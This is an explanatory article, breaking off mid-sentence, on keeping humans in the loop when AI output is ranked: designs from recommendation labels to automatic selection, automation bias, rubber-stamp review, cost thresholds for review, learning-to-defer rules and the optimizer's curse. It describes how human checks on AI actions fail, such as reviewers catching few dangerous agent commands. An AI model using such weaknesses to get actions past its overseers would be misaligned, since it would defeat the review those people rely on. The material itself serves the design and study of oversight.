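# Keeping humans in the decision when AI output is ranked: recommendation labels versus automatic selection

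## The steps between a ranked list and an automatic choice

In human review of ranked AI output, an AI system produces several candidate answers to one request, a model ranks them, and a person has some say over which one takes effect. For example, a coding assistant may offer three repairs for the same bug, or a diagnostic program may list five diseases that fit a patient's symptoms. The system's designers must decide how much of the choosing the software does. The software can show the candidates and wait for a person to choose, or it can act on the highest-scoring one before anyone has looked at the case. Several designs fall between these two.

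The decision matters because both the ranking and the reviewer can be wrong. Reviewers add delay and cost but no protection if they approve whatever comes first, and they make a good system worse if they reject good answers. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have studied versions of this problem since the 1970s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### One complaint, seven designs

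A customer writes to an online shop that his $180 coffee machine arrived with a cracked tank and asks for his money back. An AI assistant drafts four replies. One grants a full refund, one offers a replacement, one asks for a photograph and one refuses. A second model scores the drafts, and the full refund ranks highest, at 8.1 out of 10. A support worker has the complaint and the order record open on her screen. What happens next depends on the interface.

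| Design | What the worker sees | Who acts | If nobody does anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered list | Four drafts, no scores | The worker picks a draft and sends it | No reply goes out |
| Ranked list | The same drafts, with the full refund at the top | The worker picks a draft and sends it | No reply goes out |
| Recommendation label | Four drafts, with "Recommended" beside the full refund | The worker picks a draft and sends it | No reply goes out |
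| Confidence badge | A figure beside each draft, such as "90% likely to be right" | The worker picks a draft and sends it | No reply goes out |
| Preselection | The full refund already selected, the others one click away | The worker presses "Send", with or without changing the selection | No reply goes out, but the refund stays selected |
| Veto window | The full refund, a ten-minute countdown and a stop button | The system, unless the worker stops it | The refund goes out after ten minutes |
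| Automatic selection | Nothing beforehand, perhaps a log entry later | The system | The refund goes out at once |

The first four designs differ only in what they display, and under each of them the worker has to pick a draft before anything can happen. Preselection removes that step. She still presses "Send", so the shop's records still show a human approval, but if she presses it without thinking, the machine's choice goes out. Under a veto window, that choice goes out unless she stops it in time, so a customer gets $180 while she is at lunch, when under a recommendation label he would have waited. Neither default is safe in itself, since a customer with a good claim also loses something when his complaint sits unopened for a week.

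Real products mix these designs. The same draft can have a label and a badge and also be preselected. A shop can vary the design by case, for example by issuing refunds up to $50 automatically and requiring human approval above that. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for grading the risk of AI agents, accommodates this mixture. It adopts a five-level scale on which the agent contacts the human "approver" only in risk scenarios specified in advance.

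Other scales have fewer levels. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, worked with six experts to define five levels for assistants in cars: no support, a suggestion or preselection, action after approval, action unless the user vetoes it, and action without asking. They then asked 126 people which levels suited 14 functions, from changing the song to overtaking. Most averages fell between suggestion and approval, with starting a film lowest and giving a weather update highest. The survey measured stated preferences for functions described without context, so it doesn't show how well people would review an assistant's choices. The scale also puts suggestion and preselection on one level, but the refund needs a separate row for each because a careless click has different effects in the two cases.

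In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) draws the most important boundary between two arrangements: one in which a person approves each action, and one in which a person sets limits in advance, the system acts within them, and the person can veto or halt it. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are about which arrangement is meant. In the refund example, the boundary falls between preselection and the veto window.

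### Levels of automation, and the trouble with a ladder

All these scales come from a ten-level list that Sheridan and Verplank drew up in 1978 for the remote control of undersea equipment. The list ran from full human control to full computer control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) broke the single list into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

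In the shop, acquiring information means reading the complaint and fetching the order record. Analysis means working out what the customer is owed and how well each draft would serve. Selection means settling on one reply, and execution means sending it and releasing the money. The seven designs hardly differ in acquisition and analysis, since the same software reads, drafts and scores in all of them. Moving down the table, selection becomes automated gradually, and then execution becomes automated in a single step at the veto window. Even the unordered list automates some of the selection, because a worker who chooses among four drafts may never think of a fifth.

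To choose a level of automation from the model, Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to consider first how each level affects human performance, and then the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. They reasoned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, and can require new coordination from the operator. For example, a worker with a veto window has a different job from a worker with a list, because she has to watch the clock.

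Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the idea behind all of this, a single ladder on which every step towards automation is a step away from human control. The ladder leads designers to believe they must give up one to get the other. Shneiderman thinks the four functions refine the ladder but still treat full automation as the goal. He proposes a chart with two axes instead, one for the amount of automation and one for the amount of human control. A modern camera scores high on both, since it does a great deal by itself and its owner still decides what the picture will be. An airbag has high automation and low control because nobody has time to intervene. Playing the piano has low automation and high control because the point is to do it oneself.

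Shneiderman's chart marks both excessive automation and excessive human control as dangers. The example of too much automation is MCAS, the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. It depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and Boeing did not train pilots to switch it off. Too much human control also kills people, so aircraft have interlocks that keep a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers contact with the ground.

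The refund example supports the objection. If two shops both use automatic selection, both belong in the bottom row of the table. But a support team that sets the refund ceiling, sees each reply as it goes out, can recall one within the hour and can turn the system off has far more control than a team that can do none of this. Similarly, a worker with a plain recommendation label has less control than her place in the table suggests if she gets twenty seconds per complaint and her manager questions every departure from the label. Job titles are not enough to determine who has control either. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) points out that in systems built from several AI agents, a role name such as "critic" describes an expected function and may leave open who has the right to decide.

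So the table lists the default in each design but gives little information about how strong the human check is. Judging that requires looking at what the person does.

### Following the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. For example, the label recommends a full refund, and the worker presses "Send" even though the order record in the next panel shows that the shop already refunded the customer on Tuesday. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system flagged nothing. For example, the customer mentions in the last line of his message that the machine he bought gave him a mild electric shock. None of the four drafts mentions the shock and no warning appears, so the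 worker never passes the complaint to the product safety team.

Both cases count as bias only because the contrary evidence was accessible. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) makes this condition part of the concept, and requires that someone with the right expertise for the role could recognise the information as contradictory if she made the effort. If the order record takes fifteen minutes to load and the worker has one minute per complaint, the second refund still goes out, but the fault lies in the design of the job.

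Jovchevski and colleagues then separate two forms of the bias. In the weak form, a worker saves effort by treating the label as a substitute for reading the order record, which they regard as a kind of negligence when the stakes are high. In the strong form, she reads the record but trusts the system too much. She sees that the refund went out on Tuesday, supposes that the system must know something she doesn't, and sends the money again. The distinction matters for design because putting the order record in larger type might help a worker who never opened it, but would do little for one who read it and still deferred to the label.

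A sceptic can argue that the strong form isn't really a bias, because a worker who doubts her own judgement and knows the system has a good record is sensible to yield to it. Jovchevski and colleagues agree that yielding can be rational, especially where a system reliably outperforms people at a task they could not check in reasonable time, but they deny that low confidence is enough of an excuse. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant is creditworthy but isn't sure, and knows that the scoring system was trained on data with too few gig workers like this one. The officer still follows the system's "high risk" rating because of its general record. That does look like a mistake, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

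The evidence from practice that Jovchevski and colleagues cite is less clear-cut. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, pathology experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's in 67 cases. In 38 of these, the experts had been right and the AI was wrong, which Jovchevski and colleagues count as strong bias. In the other 29, the switch improved the estimate. The experts could not know beforehand which group a case would fall into, so calling only the bad switches biased relies on hindsight. Whether experts should defer to the AI depends on how often deferring helps or harms over many cases, and experiments differ widely on how often people defer and how much harm it does.

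*Deference* here means adopting the machine's choice, whether or not it is right. Jovchevski and colleagues use "epistemic deference" more narrowly, for treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. People also defer for reasons unrelated to belief. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues mention, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable but still preferred to use them, because a decision in line with the tool exposed them to less professional risk.

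Some people make the opposite error, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After seeing a system fail, they discount its advice even where it outperforms them. In the shop, a worker who remembers last month's double refund might now refuse refunds that customers are owed.

### Telling review from rubber-stamping

*Rubber-stamping* is formal human approval with no real examination of the case. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, similarly distinguishes "ceremonial" review, in which the reviewer only signs off, from "substantive" review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence and the reasoning. Its literature survey finds repeated warnings that substantive review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or when the output reads fluently. Automation bias is one cause of rubber-stamping. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*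 (2026) lists others under the name "fictional human oversight": a reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to do more than sign.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) argues that a process becomes equivalent to an automated one if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It therefore advises organisations whose reviewers rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the system is running by itself and guard against its errors accordingly. This is design advice; the law has its own tests for when a decision counts as human.

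The easiest figure for the shop to get is the approval rate, the share of recommendations that the worker accepts, but it is a poor guide to which kind of review the shop has. Two other figures describe the worker's performance. Her *catch rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that she stops, and her *false override rate* is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Suppose that the recommended reply is right for 900 of 1,000 complaints and wrong for the other 100. Four workers with very different catch rates and false override rates can have the same approval rate.

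| Worker | Wrong replies stopped, of 100 | Right replies rejected, of 900 | Catch rate | False override rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Finds most errors | 80 | 20 | 80% | 2.2% | 90% |
| Rejects one complaint in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Rejects only good replies | 0 | 100 | 0% | 11.1% | 90% |

The algebra shows why. Write *p* for the share of recommendations that are right, *C* for the catch rate and *F* for the false override rate. Then

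approval rate = *p*(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*).

Knowing *p* still leaves one equation with two unknowns, and the problem gets worse as the ranking improves. If the model is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of its recommendations, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything without checking.

Ghanem suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, since an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This comparison exposes the worker who approves everything but misses the random rejecter, because her override rate equals the error rate. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight, and that someone has to read the cases. The shop needs to know which recommendations were wrong, at least for a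 sample of complaints.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as signal detection, a concept from the psychology of perception. The reviewer picks out wrong recommendations as a radar operator picks out aircraft from noise. The standard measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*C*) − *z*(*F*), where *C* is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer rejects, *F* is the share of good ones she rejects, and *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve. The random rejecter scores zero, and the worker who finds most errors scores about 2.85. A separate measure, the criterion, describes how readily the reviewer rejects recommendations in general. It is needed because anyone can catch more errors by rejecting more. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, illustrates its measures with an overseer that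 rejects 99% of wrong recommendations but also 58% of good ones.

Neither rate measures whether the recommendation changed anyone's mind. A worker who agrees with the label might have granted the refund anyway. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, sort decisions into eight cases, according to whether the person's first choice, the advice and the final choice were each right or wrong. Only a record of the first choice can distinguish a worker whom the advice corrected from one who was right all along, and 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected one by having people decide before they saw the advice. The right-or-wrong scheme doesn't account for a worker who has four drafts to choose from, catches a wrong recommendation and then picks another wrong reply.

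The remaining measure, *calibration*, is how closely the machine's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the badge reads "90%" on 200 recommended replies and 180 of them turn out right, the machine is well calibrated at that level, but if only 140 do, it is overconfident. The ranking score of 8.1 can't be read this way, since a score can put the drafts in the correct order without giving the chance that any of them is right. Even perfect calibration may not help the worker find errors. If the badge reads "90%" on every one of the 1,000 recommendations and 900 are right, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show the worker which 100 to stop.

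## The cost of review compared with the cost of acting on the top-ranked output

A support worker saves the shop money when she stops a wrong refund, but the shop pays for her time on every complaint and loses something whenever she rejects a good reply. Six quantities are enough to work out whether her review is worthwhile.

### The point at which review stops paying

Let *p* be the chance that the top-ranked output is right, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* her false override rate. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong output that gets through, *M* the loss from rejecting a right one, and *r* the cost of one review.

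A system that acts alone loses (1 − *p*)*L* per case on average. A reviewer removes a share *c* of that loss. She costs *r* every time, plus *pfM* on average for the right outputs she rejects. Review therefore pays when

(1 − *p*)*cL* > *r* + *pfM*,

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* < (*cL* − *r*) / (*cL* + *fM*).

Suppose a wrong reply costs the shop $100 on average, a review costs $1, rejecting a right reply costs $20, and the worker rejects 2% of right replies. If she catches 60% of wrong replies, her review saves money until the top-ranked reply is right about 97.7% of the time (59/60.4). If she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers stopped in an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), that threshold falls to 90% (12.6/14). Even a perfect reviewer only breaks even at 99%, where every hundred reviews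 cost $100 and prevent one $100 loss.

Solving the same inequality for *c* gives the lowest catch rate at which review breaks even.

| Chance that the top-ranked reply is right | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 13.6% |
| 95% | 27.6% |
| 98% | 69.6% |
| 99% | No reviewer with these costs breaks even |

So as the ranking improves, the shop needs a better reviewer to justify the same dollar.

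The derivation assumes that a reviewer who catches an error fixes it at no further cost. In practice, she may have to write a fifth draft, or she may replace one wrong reply with another. If each repair costs $20, the threshold for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors drops from 0.977 to 0.971. If she replaces half of the errors she catches with another wrong reply, her effective catch rate is 30% and the threshold is 0.954.

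Medicine has used the same reasoning for decades. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) asked when a doctor should order a test before treating a patient. A test prevents some unnecessary treatments, but it also wrongly prevents some necessary ones and has costs and risks. In *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, Kohn (2009) derived a formula for when to skip the test. It is identical to the one above if treatment corresponds to sending the reply and the test corresponds to the review.

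*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a simpler rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the software is wrong exceeds the error rate after review plus the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. If the error rate after review is 2% and a review costs 1% as much as an error, review is worthwhile when the software is less than 97% likely to be right. The rule suits a reviewer who works out the answer independently and has the same error rate whatever the software does. It suits the support worker less well, because the errors that remain after her review are mostly the machine's and become fewer as the machine improves.

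### What a weak reviewer is evidence for

The calculation behind the 0.90 figure compares only acting with this reviewer and acting without her, so it doesn't establish that selection should be automatic above that level. A low catch rate is an argument against her review, but the shop could still choose to send replies automatically, find a better check, or hold the replies back.

Doctors have the option of not acting, which is why Pauker and Kassirer derived a lower threshold too. Below it, the doctor should neither treat nor test. In the shop, holding a reply back loses *M* if the reply was right and, let us suppose, nothing if it was wrong. Putting the shop's terms into Kohn's formula, review beats holding back only when

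*p* > ((1 − *c*)*L* + *r*) / ((1 − *c*)*L* + (1 − *f*)*M*).

That is 0.688 for the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and 0.825 for the one who catches 13.6%. The weak reviewer is therefore the best of the three options only between 0.825 and 0.90. The expected loss per complaint shows how the options compare on either side of that range.

| Chance that the reply is right | Send automatically | Review, 13.6% caught | Review, 60% caught | Hold back |
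|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20.00 | $18.60 | $9.32 | $16.00 |
| 90% | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.36 | $18.00 |
| 95% | $5.00 | $5.70 | $3.38 | $19.00 |

At 95%, automatic selection beats the weak reviewer, but a better reviewer beats both. At 80%, the weak reviewer beats automatic selection, and holding the reply back beats the weak reviewer. These figures overstate the benefit of holding back, since a customer who is spared a wrong reply is still waiting for an answer. In an emergency, doing nothing may be the most harmful option.

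The shop could also spend the money on better drafts. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared reviewed drafts from Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, with unreviewed drafts from the stronger Sonnet. Neither arrangement let an error through over 20 packets of work, but Haiku plus review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. Twenty packets can't settle which arrangement is safer, but they do show that adding review to a cheaper model can cost more than using a better one.

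All of this requires the shop to know its own numbers. In another test from *Counting the Bandages*, the prompt gave an AI reviewer the share of drafts that contained errors, the time a lookup took (3 minutes) and the time lost to an escaped error (10 hours). With those figures, checking every line saved time overall once the error rate exceeded 4.5%, and the AI reviewer did switch from checking almost nothing to checking almost everything near that point. In practice, a shop has to estimate its own error rate. Lonkar recommends recording how often reviewers correct errors, accept errors, change right outputs needlessly, and pass unclear cases on to someone else. With a later audit of the same cases, the shop can calculate *c* and *f* from these records.

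Automatic selection can leave a business without records of how often the AI is right. In the model of *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), only completed reviews reveal whether the AI's answer was right. A shop that stops reviewing when the AI is right 95% of the time may therefore not notice when a new product line lowers that rate to 85%, unless it keeps checking a sample.

### Sending only the doubtful cases to a person

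The threshold applies to individual complaints as well as to averages. Suppose the top-ranked reply is again right for 900 of 1,000 complaints, but half of the complaints are routine and half are difficult. The reply is right for 99% of the routine ones and 81% of the difficult ones, and the system can distinguish the two kinds. The savings below are relative to sending all 1,000 replies automatically.

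| Policy | Saving over 1,000 complaints |
|---|---|
| Weak reviewer (13.6% caught) checks everything | $0 |
| Weak reviewer checks the difficult half | $630 |
| The shop holds back the difficult half | $1,400 |
| Better reviewer (60% caught) checks everything | $4,640 |
| Better reviewer checks the difficult half | $5,038 |

Both reviewers are worth more if they leave the routine complaints alone. The gain depends entirely on knowing which complaints are difficult.

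*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the classic rule for a program with a *reject option*, meaning that it may decline to answer. As *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) formulates the rule, if an error costs 1 and declining costs *d*, the program should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *d* or less. This is because answering loses 1 minus that probability on average, while declining loses *d*. In the shop, *d* is $1/$100, so the system would decline to answer every complaint where it is at most 99% sure. The threshold is the same as for a perfect reviewer, because Chow's rule gives declining a fixed cost whatever the person then does.

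Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities, and models differ in how accurate theirs are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of answer.

Separate thresholds also make sense because some mistakes cost more than others. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They assumed that a missed warm day costs 100 units, a false alarm 3 and an expert's review 1. If the expert is always right, a "safe" prediction should go to her when its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction when that chance exceeds 33%. Similarly, a shop might review refunds at a much lower level of doubt than requests for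 a photograph.

Research on *learning to defer* takes the person's ability into account. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) trained a model to decide which cases to hand over based on whether it or the person would probably do better. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state the standard rule, which is to hand over a case if the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of the model's best answer. For example, if the system is 70% sure of its reply to a complaint about warranty law and the worker gets 60% of such complaints right, Chow's rule sends the complaint to her, but learning to defer does not. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to add a penalty for using the expert's time. In their tests, Madras and colleagues found that learning-to-defer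 models were more accurate than models with a plain reject option at every rate of handing over.

That advantage doesn't always hold in practice, because the model needs enough data to learn who is good at what. On the Columbia River, Chow's rule cost 0.416 units a day. Yu and colleagues' method, which estimated the risk of error from six kinds of signal, cost 0.567, even though it ranked the errors slightly better. Two adapted versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310, more than the 0.596 for a fully automatic system with a cost-adjusted threshold. The experts were simulated and the costs were illustrative. The six-signal method beat Chow's rule on six of 12 other prediction models. An organization with reliable confidence scores may therefore do well enough with a simple cut-off.

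Yu and colleagues also prove that handing any set of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model. In their test, they predicted a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, and the measured break-even point fell between 90% and 95%.

These results may not apply directly to a recommendation label. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) explains that learning to defer determines whether the model or the person decides. A label instead gives information to a person who decides every case. A worker who gets 90% of complaints right by herself may do better or worse once she sees "Recommended" beside a draft, so the shop has to measure *c* and *f* with the label on the screen.

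Reviewers' time is also limited. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) divides yes-or-no cases into three regions: automatic acceptance, human review and automatic rejection. If the number of reviews is fixed, reviewers are perfect and all errors are equally serious, the best cases to review are those with a probability closest to one half. Yu and colleagues show that when some errors are more serious than others, reviewers should instead take the cases where review reduces expected loss the most. Each extra review then reduces expected loss by no more than the one before it.

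### Irreversible errors, shared blind spots and long queues

The loss from an error depends on whether someone can undo it. If the shop can recall a wrong reply within the hour, cutting the average loss from $100 to $20, the threshold for the 60% reviewer falls from 0.977 to 0.887. If a wrong action irretrievably exposes customers' bank details and the loss is $10,000, the threshold for the 13.6% reviewer rises from 0.90 to 0.999. Higher stakes strengthen the case for some check, but a weak check can still be inadequate. At *p* = 0.99, the expected loss is $100 with automatic selection, about $88 with her review and about $20 if the system doesn't act. A reviewer would need to catch about 82% of errors to do better than not acting.

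Rare, severe errors are also hard to rule out with data because, as Lonkar stresses, a test with no observed errors still leaves an upper limit on the error rate above zero. If the shop has checked 300 actions and found no such exposure, the true rate could still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. At $10,000 per exposure, that would be an average loss of $100 per action. Lonkar therefore wants separate limits on critical errors, which good results elsewhere cannot offset. An average can also obscure a loss so large that the organisation would not survive to benefit from later savings.

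*Shared blind spots* lower the reviewer's catch rate, and this may not show up in a test. The *c* in the formula is the share of this ranker's errors that she catches. Suppose she catches 60% of errors in a training exercise, but half of the ranker's real errors come from a faulty order record, which she also reads and has no reason to doubt. She catches none of those, so her catch rate at work is 30% and the threshold drops from 0.977 to 0.954. A second reviewer who reads the same record would miss those errors too.

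*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this overlap mathematically. It assumes that people neglect the overlap and count shared evidence twice, as if two people who had read the same newspaper were independent witnesses. Because of this error, a sufficiently accurate AI does better alone than with a human who takes its advice, whereas a human who combined the machine's information with their own optimally would always add something. If the overlap is severe, the AI does better alone as soon as it is more accurate than the unaided human, but if the overlap is mild, it needs a larger lead. A reviewer with access to different evidence, such as a phone call to the customer, can therefore be more valuable than one who reads the same screen more carefully.

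Review can save less money as volume rises, because tired reviewers miss more errors. Suppose that the reply is right 95% of the time and that the worker catches 60% of errors when she reviews 100 complaints a day. Her review then saves $1.62 per complaint, or $162 a day. If the shop sends her 300 complaints a day and her catch rate falls to 30%, she saves 12 cents per complaint, or $36 a day. The 200 extra complaints reduce the shop's savings by $126 a day, even though each would have been worth reviewing at the old catch rate.

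Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from about 83% at the start of the morning to about 72% by the end. Lower specificity means more false alarms, so *f* can worsen during a shift as well as *c*. Their system tracks an expert's recent record and hands over fewer cases when her accuracy drops. It outperformed standard learning to defer on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, also model how accuracy depends on the number of cases the system has already sent to the person. Accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls, so after the warm-up each hand-over leaves her less able to deal with the next one. Both groups tested their systems on simulated people, so the size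 of the benefit for a real support team is unknown.

### Why the winning score is too high

Every calculation so far needs a value of *p* for the top-ranked output. The ranking score, which is the obvious source, tends to overstate that output's quality even if the ranker has no bias towards any candidate. Scores are noisy, and an output whose score happens to be too high is more likely to come first. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

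The top-ranked draft's score is at least as high as the truly best draft's, and its true quality is no higher. Its score minus its true quality is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best draft. If the scores are unbiased, the best draft's difference averages zero, so the top-ranked draft's difference averages at least zero.

The effect is largest when the candidates are equally good, because noise alone then determines which one scores highest. The middle column below gives Smith and Winkler's figures for equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed noise, as reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). The last column gives the chance that the top score exceeds the candidates' true quality by more than one standard deviation.

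| Equally good drafts | Average overstatement by the top score, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of clearing the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

Suppose the shop automatically sends any reply that scores above 8, every draft deserves a 7, and the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 1. A single draft will score above 8 about one time in six. If the assistant writes ten drafts and submits the one with the highest score, the shop will send a reply about four times in five, even though the drafts are no better.

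The overstatement shrinks when one draft is clearly better than the others. With three drafts whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the top-scored draft is the best one 73% of the time, and its score overstates its value by 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22 instead of 0.54, and in their 2007 correction they attributed the mistake to their simulation. When the values lie two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. Shared errors also reduce the overstatement, because a ranker that overrates every draft equally gives none of them an unfair lead.

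Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate of quality, which pulls high scores down. In the simplest case, with the average score *m* as the prior estimate, the adjusted score is

*m* + *w*(*s* − *m*), where *w* = (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of the noise).

Here *s* is the raw score. If the drafts average 6.5, and quality and noise have equal variance, *w* is one half and the full-refund draft's score falls from 8.1 to 7.3. If all ten drafts are equally good, *w* is zero, every score shrinks to the average, and the overstatement of 1.54 standard deviations disappears. The shop must estimate the two variances and the expected quality from past cases, and a wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place, according to *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019).

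Shrinking every score by the same factor leaves the order unchanged, so the same draft still wins. The order can change if some scores are noisier than others, because ranking by raw scores favours the noisier candidates, as *Decision System Engineering* (2026) notes. Suppose the refund's 8.1 is a rough guess with a *w* of 0.4, and the replacement's 7.8 is a solid estimate with a *w* of 0.9. The adjusted scores are 7.14 and 7.67, so the replacement should carry the label. The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, finds that estimating a winner's value accurately and minimising regret over the choice call for different corrections.

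A shop that uses a confidence badge should check its calibration on past winners. A badge can be well calibrated over all drafts and still mislead on the winner, because the other drafts' scores also affect how likely the winner's score is to be accurate. An 8.1 is more likely to be too high by chance if the other drafts score about 5 than if they score about 8. A badge tuned on the best of four drafts may also be too optimistic on the best of ten. If the badge reads "98%" on winners that are right only 95% of the time, a shop with a 60% reviewer and a threshold of 97.7% will stop reviewing and lose $1.62 per complaint.

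## How well models rank outputs and state their confidence

Whether the shop should review a reply depends on how often the top-ranked reply is right. To send only the difficult complaints to a person, the shop also needs a system that can identify them. Researchers have tested both abilities in models working without a human reviewer. Current models do well when they can try something out and measure the result. They are much less reliable when the choice is a matter of judgement. In those cases, irrelevant features such as the order of the candidates can change which one wins.

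### Tasks with a checkable answer

A coding assistant that has written three fixes for a bug can run each one against a set of tests. It can then use the results to rank the fixes, instead of guessing which is best, and to help write a fourth.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models use experimental results. It has eight open-ended problems from AI research, each with a score for the solution. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model uses the outcome to design the next one. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the baseline. The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, meaning it needed about 43% of the computing to reach the same score. The size of this lead is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15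 to 4.37. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

*TasteVal* gives the model the problem, but in other research somebody has to choose it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. No test run beforehand can show whether a question is worth asking, though a score can show how well a study answers it.

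One way round this is to measure something that stands in for value. *TastyBench* used the speed at which a paper gains citations, and asked models to predict from summaries which of two papers would gain them faster. The models did badly, but the benchmark's developers suspect that citation speed is a flawed measure of a good project, so the result may be weak evidence about the models' judgement. The shop would have a similar problem if it ranked replies by customer satisfaction, which is easy to measure. The top-ranked draft would often be one that offered a full refund, whether or not the shop owed it.

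### Choosing an experiment or a proposal

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models each read seven recent papers on language processing, once as a single agent and once as a team of copies. For each paper, the agent or team proposed five small experiments, set a threshold that each result would have to pass, estimated the chance that it would pass, and ranked the five. A separate agent then ran every experiment, including those ranked last, and three auditor models judged the completed experiments. The study produced 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

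The agents' first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of the sets, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of skill, because always taking the experiment that the agent wrote first would have worked almost as well. The agents' choice was better by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five descriptions chose about as well as the agents. The agents' first choice was no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new, a standard that 194 of the 415 experiments met.

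The agents largely ranked their experiments in the order they wrote them. They ranked the first one top in 47% of the sets, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. Agents also tended to write the obvious ideas first. To identify obvious ideas, Kanke asked each model to list follow-up experiments after reading only the paper. Of the experiments agents wrote first, 61% matched an idea on one of these lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth.

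The auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, so some of the 38% may come from a shared preference for safe experiments. Two of the three auditors were among the six models that wrote the proposals, and no human experts ranked the same sets. However, the agents had the information that all five experiments would run, and they might rank more carefully if only the first choice went ahead.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compares models with people as judges of research proposals. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, feeling strongly confident, had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed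 60% of the time and the weakest about 41%, while guessing would agree 50% of the time.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so most scores were indistinguishable from guessing. Baig and colleagues note that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

These are rates of agreement, and nobody knows which proposals were truly better. Suppose that every pair does have a right answer and that each researcher independently finds it with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability

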